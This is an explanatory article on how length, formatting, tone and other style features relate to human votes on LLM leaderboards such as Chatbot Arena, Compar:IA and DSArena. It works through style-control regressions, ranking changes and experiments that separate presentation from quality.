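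Even a clear association between friendliness and winning might come from the prompts. Suppose Llama 3 wins 60% of 500 battles on creative prompts and 40% of 500 on technical ones, whatever its tone. It is friendlier than its opponent in 80% of the creative battles and 40% of the technical ones. It then wins 320 of the 600 battles in which it is friendlier (53%) and 180 of the other 400 (45%). Its win rate is 8 points higher when it is friendlier, even though friendliness has no effect. The gap disappears within each type of prompt.

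### Having a model propose the features

The analysts had thought of friendliness in advance, so they could have missed other traits that mattered more. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, therefore had GPT-4o read small batches of battles and propose ways the two models' answers differed, such as "formal" against "friendly". Two cheaper models then saw each pair of answers in both orders and judged which answer had more of each trait. *VibeCheck* discarded traits that the judges hardly agreed on or that barely distinguished the models. It then looked for new traits in the battles where the existing ones did not reveal which model wrote which answer.

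The researchers applied this method to Llama 3's battles against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 used more bold text, humour and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with winning. In new battles, the discovered traits correctly identified Llama 3's answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a list of ten traits that GPT-4o had written without seeing the battles. But traits that distinguish two models may not be the ones voters care about. The discovered traits predicted votes correctly 60% of the time after one round, compared with 61% for GPT-4o's list.

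Splitting the prompts by type was more informative, because pooling the votes partly cancels out opposite effects. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on scientific and technical ones, where logical rigour mattered most.

The results also vary from run to run, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledged. Findeis and colleagues ran VibeCheck on expert and non-expert votes on the same 1,000 comparisons. The two lists of traits shared no names, although some traits clearly overlapped, such as "Tone and Empathy" and "Tone". A model may also fail to detect weaknesses it shares with the models it compares. When Dunlap and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with people's, VibeCheck found most of the differences human readers had listed, but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

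### Finding features without looking at the votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, identified features of the answers without using the votes. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 features.

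A language model wrote a description of each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature was prominent. A second model used only that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description if the labels matched the feature's actual values. Testing 32 descriptions at the usual 5% level would let one or two useless ones pass by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of tests. They then estimated how each feature related to winning, adjusting for length.

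Win rates on Arena were 31 points lower for answers that refused the request and 19 points higher for answers with headings, lists or bold text. Both differences are much larger than the one for friendly tone, and both fit what VibeCheck found about Llama 3. The analysis left out questions with a single correct answer, so it covers mainly the open-ended prompts on which Llama 3 did well. It also doesn't establish that these features caused the differences in win rate.

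Many of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, but voters preferred the unsafe answer. When Movva and colleagues reversed such votes and recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. The new ranking reflects the researchers' view of safety and no longer measures what Arena's visitors preferred, but it shows how much a single feature can affect ratings.

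Another study of Arena votes, *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025), concluded from weak evidence that people have no common preferences on subjective prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer in 10,794 battles, then used an algorithm to sort the reasons into two groups by meaning. The groups bore no relation to which answer had won. But the algorithm divides the reasons along whatever difference is largest, perhaps content against style, and that need not be the difference between winning and losing answers. The large average effects of refusals and formatting are evidence that people do share some preferences.

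Features that people can understand don't capture everything that predicts a choice. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared how well five methods predicted the choices of three AI judges on 27,734 pairs of answers, including some from Arena. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sparse autoencoder like Movva and colleagues' gave 18 features with reliable descriptions and scored 0.61 to 0.66. Methods that learned from the judges' choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but gave at most six such features.

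Some newer methods start from reasons given by a language model. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model explains choices between pairs of options and then condenses the explanations into named dimensions. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), AI judges compare items in pairs, and a statistical model combines their reasons. These reasons may differ from those of human voters. Wedgwood and colleagues found that all three AI judges favoured answers that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while people tended to vote against such answers.

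## Arena's style control: adjusting rankings for length, formatting and tone

The analyses of Llama 3 linked winning to several traits of its answers, such as bold text and humour, but did not adjust the ranking. Since August 2024, Arena has also published ratings with style control, which tries to remove the effect of such traits by adding differences between the two responses' features to the Bradley-Terry regression.

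### Why matching answers wastes votes

A simpler way to remove the effect of length would be to keep only battles in which both answers are about equally long. But two answers usually differ in several features at once, and requiring each additional feature to match removes more votes. Suppose the lengths are within 10% of each other in a fifth of battles, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages each match in 40%. If these matches are independent, all four occur in only 1.3% of battles. A cell with 1,300 votes would keep about 17, and its standard error would rise from 1.4 to 12 percentage points.

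The remaining battles would also be unusual. They would presumably include many simple factual questions, because two answers are most likely to match when both are short and plain.

A regression can use every battle to estimate how the chance of winning changes with one feature when the models and other features stay the same.

### The regression and its normalisation

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* set out the method. For a battle between models i and j,

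log odds that i beats j = ξ_i − ξ_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

As before, ξ is a model's score. The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold passages and lists. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The γ's are style coefficients, which are the same for every model and are estimated together with the scores.

Twenty extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one, so LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values:

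(feature_i − feature_j) / (feature_i + feature_j)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. LMSYS then normalises this value, presumably by dividing it by its standard deviation across all battles, which makes the coefficients of different features comparable. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that also adjusts for length, instead divides the plain difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. If that standard deviation were 300 tokens, both pairs of answers would get 0.07.

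The ratio needs special treatment for features that an answer may lack, such as headers. Otherwise, it equals 1 both for one header against none and for ten headers against none, and it is undefined when neither answer has any.

When two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only ξ_i − ξ_j remains. The gap between two style-controlled ratings therefore estimates how often one model would beat the other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

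This estimate depends on each model sometimes writing longer answers than its opponent and sometimes shorter ones. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the ratio would be close to half the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths. Like ξ_i − ξ_j, that is a difference between two fixed numbers, one for each model, so the fit could barely separate the effect of length from skill.

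### One battle with and without the length term

In the earlier example, A wins 60% of its battles against B overall, but 65% when A's answer is longer and 40% when B's is. If the longer answer always has 650 tokens and the shorter one 350, the ratio of their difference to their total is 300/1,000 = 0.3. If the standard deviation is also 0.3, z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

Without a length term, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 70 rating points. With one, the fit has to satisfy two equations:

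gap + γ = ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619

gap − γ = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405

The solution is a gap of 0.107 and a length coefficient of 0.512. A now leads by only 19 rating points. For a single battle, the two versions predict these chances that A wins:

| Length of A's and B's answers | Without the length term | With the length term |
|---|---|---|
| 650 and 350 tokens | 60% | 65% |
| 500 and 500 tokens | 60% | 52.7% |
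| 350 and 650 tokens | 60% | 40% |

The style-controlled rating corresponds to the middle row. No battle in the example had answers of equal length, so the 52.7% depends on assuming that the log odds change linearly between the two observed cases.

### The results of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
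|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56.2% of otherwise even battles. The same increase in lists, headers or bold text gives a win rate below 51%. The formatting coefficients are about two to four times as large when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

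The adjustment changed many positions. These are ranks under the rule that lets models with overlapping intervals share a place:

| Model | Overall | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok 2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

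The two small models fell furthest. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first overall and on hard prompts, where it now tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

A feature with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank substantially, because the adjustment to the model's score is roughly the coefficient multiplied by the average difference between its answers and its opponents' on that feature. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Its answers presumably had much less formatting than its opponents' but weren't much shorter. Either adjustment alone put Grok 2 mini in 15th place.

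When models are closely rated, adjusting for length can lower a model several places even if its answers are only modestly longer than its opponents'. A model whose answers are half a standard deviation longer would lose about 22 rating points. In November 2026, 30 points separated first place from about twelfth.

LMSYS warned that these coefficients come from observational data, not an experiment. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and more correct, in which case adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for correctness. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

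### Adding emoji and tone

By spring 2025, newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, so *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself.

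| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Length again had by far the largest coefficient. The coefficients for tone were similar in size to those for formatting, and emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone.

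Chen and colleagues also made a win-rate matrix in which the competitors are tones instead of models. Each cell is the share of battles that the tone in the row won against the tone in the column:

| | Very positive | Positive | Very negative | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | – | 55% | 57% | 64% | 78% |
| Positive | 45% | – | 60% | 59% | 71% |
| Very negative | 43% | 40% | – | 54% | 65% |
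| Neutral | 36% | 41% | 46% | – | 64% |
| Negative | 22% | 29% | 35% | 36% | – |

The majorities fit a single order, in which very negative answers rank a surprising third. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were responses to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted harshness. If so, their rank reflects the prompts more than a general taste for insults. Chen and colleagues gave no battle counts, so the 54% win rate of very negative answers against neutral ones could be due to chance.

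The other win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone because they don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers. If the newer, more expressive models were also better, that would partly explain why very positive answers beat neutral ones.

When the regression included emoji and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

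### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 after the private testing that Singh and colleagues described. This version ranked second on Arena, but it was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules for companies.

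The downloadable version came 32nd, according to the blogger Goedecke. The two versions may differ in more than style, so the 30-place gap between them doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Goedecke's explanation is that people are more easily impressed when they read answers only to compare them than when they need an answer to get work done.

Style control can remove only the effects of the features it measures. Before Chen and colleagues added tone, Maverick's score still included any advantage it gained from sounding enthusiastic, except where enthusiasm correlated with length or formatting. Even afterwards, the score would have included the effects of other habits that voters liked. No regression could solve the main problem, which was that the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could use.

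The experimental version of Maverick remained popular with voters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboards, includes an example ranking based on battles between April and July 2025. Without style control, experimental Maverick ranks ninth with 1,067 points, 57 behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place.

### What the default ranking adjusts for now

Arena runs ten leaderboards, according to its 2026 announcement releasing their full history. It publishes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The other six, which cover web development, images and video, have only one version.

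Arena's text leaderboard appears to use style control by default. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, calls the style-controlled version the "default view". It gave Gemini 4 Carbon a style-controlled score of 1,527.5 on October 28, 2026, in line with the 1,527 on Arena's own page in November. When the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the Arena site's top ten was missing from the published data, Arena's staff updated the style-controlled table.

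This default most likely adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text, but not for tone. Chen and colleagues had planned to add tone to every category, but LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, describes the style control data only as token and formatting counts. Since May 2026, the fit has also included the terms for position and for models from the same company.

LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time on the text leaderboard, but they don't apply to every task. In August 2025, it noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied those effects.

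### The same regression for data-science agents

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of regression in *DSArena* to study which reports people prefer from AI agents that analyse data. A user uploads a dataset and a task, and chooses one model. The platform adds a second, and each writes and runs code to produce a full report. The user then votes without knowing which model wrote which report. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

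The regression has a term for position and nine for features of the run and the report:

log odds that A beats B = δ + η_A − η_B + α₁z₁ + … + α₉z₉

Here η is a model's score, and δ is any advantage of being shown in position A. Each feature difference is

z = [ln(1 + q_A) − ln(1 + q_B)] / s

where q is the feature's value, such as the number of figures, and s is the standard deviation of the numerator across all battles. Like Arena's ratio, this depends mostly on proportional differences. But it also copes with zeros, and ten figures against none counts as a larger difference than one against none.

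Sun and colleagues fitted the regression once for each feature separately and once with all nine together. They reported odds ratios, e^α, which are the factors by which the win odds change when z rises by 1:

| Feature | Win rate of the report with more | Odds ratio, separate | Odds ratio, joint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) |
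| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 (0.74 to 1.55) |
| Model turns | 62.4% | 1.51 | 0.99 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.32) |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.14) |

Figures, running time and tables mattered most. An odds ratio of 1.68 raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 62.7%, compared with 56.2% for length on Arena. Wordier reports won 68.3% of battles, but with the other features held fixed there was no clear preference for more words. The interval for word count is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction.

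The row for tokens shows why the regression needs a score for each model. Runs with more tokens won only half their battles, yet the separate odds ratio for using more tokens is 1.56. This can happen if some weak models use many tokens, which hides the fact that a given model tends to do better when it uses more.

Running time is harder to interpret. Users probably don't enjoy waiting, so its odds ratio of 1.59 presumably reflects better analysis that the other features don't capture. The ratio may also be too high. When users stopped an unfinished run after the other model had finished, four in five did so within ten minutes. If those battles produced no vote, the data underrepresent people who dislike slow runs.

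Sun and colleagues gave no estimate of the position effect. The platform places the two reports at random, so position shouldn't favour any model in the long run.

Unlike Arena, DSArena uses the regression only to explain votes. It ranks the models with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Claude Opus 5 is first with 1,858 points and GPT-5.6 Sol is second with 1,725, which implies Opus would win 68% of battles between the two. Adjusting the ranking for figures and tables would make little sense if they help make a data analysis useful.

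Users could also tick reasons for their vote, and did so in 1,751 battles. They chose "More complete" in 61% of these, "More accurate" in 48%, "Better charts" in 32% and "Faster" in 11%. The researchers refitted the ranking for each reason, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the battles where users ticked "More accurate". But a battle is included only if the user ticked that reason for preferring the winner. A model that is more accurate but loses because of its charts gets no credit for its accuracy, so the "More accurate" ranking doesn't directly measure which model is the most accurate.

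DSArena's users brought their own data and tasks, so Goedecke's explanation would suggest that appearances influence them less. Sun and colleagues compared the users' choices with those of three AI judges in 500 of the battles. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges did so 56.7% of the time. The 69.7% is well above the 57.2% for all battles, so the 500 were probably not a simple random sample, or the researchers counted figures differently. In 37 battles, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these, while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. The 40.5% has a standard error of 8 points because there were so few battles, and the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct.

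## Compar:IA in 2026: which features of an answer go with winning in French votes

LMSYS could not say whether style control removes a bias or removes part of what makes an answer good. A study of French votes examines this question with more features and different voters. The votes come from Compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate.

Compar:IA opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena, but after each vote it also estimates how much energy the answers used. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that 89% of its prompts were in French. Schools and universities use the site widely. Because it requires no account and collects no information on voters' age or occupation, nobody can check how they differ from the French public.

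*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 decisive French votes from Compar:IA's July 2026 data release. Zilinskas works on Compar:IA. The main results cover the 116 models with at least 100 battles. The site drew 72% of the pairs at random, and users picked both models in another 19%.

### Measuring what the voter had seen

In 11.2% of the battles, the conversation continued after the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues cut off each conversation at the vote and removed any hidden reasoning they could identify. Otherwise the regression would have linked votes to text the voters had not read. Text written after the vote might even depend on it, because voting reveals the models' names.

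The researchers then measured 13 features in three families:

| Family | Features |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Headers, list items, bold passages, code blocks, emoji |
| Length | Tokens |
| Language | Three readability scores, two measures of vocabulary variety, average sentence length, share of long sentences |

The simpler measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text grows, because common words keep coming back. The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, avoids most of this problem by calculating the ratio in a sliding window of 50 words and averaging the results. For a text of N words,

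MATTR = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_(N−49)) / (50 × (N − 49))

where u₁ is the number of different words among words 1 to 50, u₂ the number among words 2 to 51, and so on.

If a 50-word passage contains 40 different words, its type-token ratio and MATTR are both 0.8. Repeating the passage once lowers the type-token ratio to 40/100 = 0.4, but MATTR stays at 0.8 because every window of 50 words still contains each word as often as the original passage did. MATTR therefore does not detect repetition over distances longer than its window, but it is almost unrelated to length in the French data.

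### Three estimates for bold text

The regression has the same form as Arena's, but for each feature it uses the difference between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, instead of a ratio. The two sets of coefficients are therefore not comparable.

The estimate for bold text depends heavily on which other features are in the regression:

| Other features in the regression | Change in win odds per standard deviation of bold | Win rate in an otherwise even match |
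|---|---|---|
| None | +27.0% | 55.9% |
| Other formatting | +19.0% | 54.3% |
| Other formatting, length and language | +11.0% | 52.6% |

In an even match, the odds of winning are 1. Raising them by 19% gives 1.19, which is a win rate of 1.19/2.19, or 54.3%. The same increase changes the win rate less in a lopsided match. If a model would otherwise win 80% of the time, its odds rise from 4 to 4.76 and its win rate rises to 82.6%.

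The estimate shrinks because bold text, other formatting and length tend to go together, as on Arena. A feature tested alone gets credit for everything that comes with it. If two standardised features have coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ and a correlation of ρ, then for small effects

coefficient of feature 1 when tested alone ≈ γ₁ + ρ × γ₂

Suppose bold and length each add 0.10 to the log odds and their correlation is 0.6. If bold is tested alone, its estimate is 0.16, or 17% higher odds instead of 11%. The estimates for headers and lists fall even more than bold's when the regression includes all five formatting features, from 22.3% to 9.1% for headers and from 16.8% to 6.6% for lists.

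The last row of the table covers only 127,092 battles, since some answers lacked a language measurement, often because they were shorter than 50 words. On those same battles, the estimate for bold falls from 20.4% with formatting alone to 11.0% with everything included. Capping the largest 1% of differences in each direction raises the 19.0% estimate for all battles to 22.3%.

With all 13 features in the regression, the main results are:

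| Feature | Change in win odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| MATTR | +16.8% |
| Bold | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headers | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% |
| Type-token ratio | −26.3% |

A low type-token ratio is mostly a sign of a long answer, so the last row doesn't mean that French voters dislike a varied vocabulary. Part of the advantage of longer answers appears in that row, and the 8.3% for length therefore understates that advantage. The 16.8% for MATTR is also for answers with the same type-token ratio. It would probably be smaller without that condition, because the two measures overlap.

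MATTR remains positively associated with winning when function words such as "le" and "de" are excluded (+11.7%), or when capitalised words are excluded as a rough way to remove names (+13.3%). But technical terms also raise MATTR, so voters may be rewarding specific content rather than varied vocabulary itself.

Much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. Without a score for each model, the estimate for bold is 29.1% and the one for MATTR is 32.3%, because the models that people prefer also tend to use more bold and more varied words. The features add little to predictions of single votes. Adding length and language to a regression that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%, measured on the votes used to fit it.

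### Short and long conversations

For 88.7% of the votes, the voter had seen only one answer from each model. Bold text mattered much more in these single-turn battles than in longer conversations:

| Feature | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

In an even match, these estimates for bold correspond to win rates of 56.5% and 51.8%. When the regression includes length and language, the figure for bold falls from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the figure for MATTR falls only from 16.2% to 13.7%.

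Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers may be signals that help readers find the important points. These signals might matter less once a voter has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals helped people learn from teaching materials. But the benefit did not depend on how much the learners already knew, so the meta-analysis does not directly support a weaker effect in longer conversations.

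The researchers also warn that voters choose whether to continue a conversation. The number of turns, unlike the type of task, therefore depends partly on the answers. Someone who gets one excellent and one poor answer may vote at once, while someone who gets two mediocre ones may continue. The two groups of battles could therefore differ in many ways besides how much the voter had read.

Part of the drop for bold may also come from how the study measures formatting. It includes all the text visible at the vote, so ten extra bold passages may be a smaller difference over five turns than in a single answer. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the estimates for lists and length fell only slightly.

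Length shows a similar pattern within answers. An increase of one standard deviation in length goes with 44.6% higher win odds when the answers are shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they are longer. This supports Arena's use of a ratio for length.

### Code blocks help in some tasks and hurt in others

Code blocks are boxes that set off computer code from the text around them. Over all the votes, their association with winning was close to zero (+0.8%, with an interval from −0.8% to +4.5%). The result looks different when the battles are split by task:

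| Task | Battles | Code blocks | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | −1.0% | +26.7%* |
| Writing | 12,587 | −6.1%* | +15.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +13.1%* | +28.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +6.4% | +19.1%* |
| List or table | 2,956 | +16.8%* | +7.8% |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | −4.5% | +34.7%* |
| Advice | 2,618 | −1.5% | +38.9%* |
| Translation | 2,451 | +23.2%* | −11.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +10.3% | +16.3% |

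An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero. In an even match, an answer with one standard deviation more code blocks has an estimated win rate of 53.1% on coding tasks and 48.4% on writing tasks. Averaging the log odds of all nine groups, weighted by battles, gives +1.4%, close to the pooled result. Voters seem to like code blocks in coding tasks and dislike them in writing tasks, but an analyst who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that they are indifferent.

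These intervals are not adjusted for the number of estimates. The study tested five formatting features in nine tasks, so about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if formatting had no effect. Seventeen do, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be chance, though any single result could be. The opposite results for code and writing are more credible than most because they are plausible and rest on large groups, whereas the +23.2% for translation comes from far fewer battles.

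The task labels are also rough. The researchers assigned them with unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other", which the table leaves out.

Splitting by subject revealed less. The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The smaller subjects had wide intervals, so their order means little.

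### Large moves in the ranking

Adjusting for formatting alone left the ratings as a whole almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.985 between the old and new ones. Even so, some models near the top moved a long way:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Rank adjusted for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
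| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

A 19% increase in the odds of winning equals about 30 rating points, enough to move a model up many places where ratings are close.

Adjusting for all 13 features lowered the correlation to 0.931 and moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's leaderboard uses style control by default. On July 27, 2026, turning it off moved GPT-5.3 from first to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to second. Many people would find the adjusted positions more believable, but that doesn't show the adjustment is right, because their expectations come from other rankings. The adjustment also leaves some surprises, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked fourth either way, well above the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

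### Adjusted ranks did not match benchmarks better

If formatting and length only distort the votes, removing their effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability from the research group Epoch AI, and six specific benchmarks. They compared rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

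| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
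| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement in all seven comparisons, but none of the differences is clearly larger than chance. The comparisons are also not independent, because they share many of the same models. For the Epoch index, adjusting for formatting changed the agreement by −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The full adjustment lowered it by 0.081, with an interval that only just includes zero.

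The result counts against the idea that the adjustment reveals ability that voters had overlooked, but the test is weak. The Epoch index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard. Benchmarks also mostly check whether the final answer is right, so a clearer explanation doesn't raise a model's score even if it helps the reader.

By contrast, adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation with Arena's rankings in all four comparisons, for example from 0.768 to 0.808 with Arena's style-controlled ranking. These differences could also be due to chance, and Arena's rankings come from votes that may share the same biases.

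### Two explanations that fit the same votes

One explanation of the French results is that formatting sways voters whatever the answer contains. Another is that better answers tend to be better presented. An author who knows which three points matter can put them in bold, and an answer with more to say needs more headers. Adjusting for formatting would remove a bias if the first explanation is right, but it would remove some of the credit for better answers if the second is.

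An invented example shows why the votes can't separate them. Suppose half of all answers are well organised, and voters care only about that. A well-organised answer beats a badly organised one 60% of the time, and all other battles are even. Well-organised answers contain bold text 80% of the time and the others only 20%. When an answer with bold text meets one without, there is a 64% chance that only the bold one is well organised and a 4% chance of the reverse. The answer with bold text therefore wins

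0.64 × 60% + 0.04 × 40% + 0.32 × 50% = 56%

of these battles, although nobody cares about bold text. If voters instead cared only about bold and gave it a 56% win rate, the regression would produce the same coefficient. Yet deleting the bold text would cost a model nothing in the first case and 6 points in the second. A score for each model doesn't solve this, because the same model writes some answers that are better organised than others.

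In the French data, models that use more formatting have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This might be because formatting raises a model's rating, or because better models also format more.

In other data sets, the answers people prefer are not always the ones that serve them best. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that winning answers were longer and that preference was associated with lower scores on safety criteria. In *WorldPM* (2025), adjusting predictions of human preferences for length and formatting changed the results considerably for Arena votes but hardly at all for a set of expert judgments. Experts may be less easily swayed by these features, but the two sets also differ in other ways, such as quality control.

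Asking voters for their reasons would probably not settle the matter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*) studied 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as measures of the seven qualities based on the answers' text. People's stated reasons for their choices reflected the qualities they perceived more than the features the researchers measured. A voter may sincerely report choosing the more helpful answer without knowing whether its headers made it seem more helpful.

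### Experiments on length

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing an answer's presentation but not its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two versions of the same answer that differed mainly in one feature. They tested length and structure on 100 Arena questions each, and three people judged each pair.

The longer version won only 33.7% of the 89 pairs left after ties, with a standard error of 5 points, so people clearly disliked the extra words. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which presumably produced padding. Longer answers that win real battles must therefore usually offer more than extra words.

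Lawyers reacted differently to longer answers that could contain new material. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at different levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was almost always longer. In a follow-up, they regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one. When lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

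Yang and colleagues split this change with a simple model. If Q is the advantage of quality and L the advantage of length, then

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

which gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. Length thus accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original lead. As the researchers acknowledge, L is not purely a bias, because the longer version of the weaker document may have contained more useful analysis.

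Length can also make people trust an answer more than they should. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
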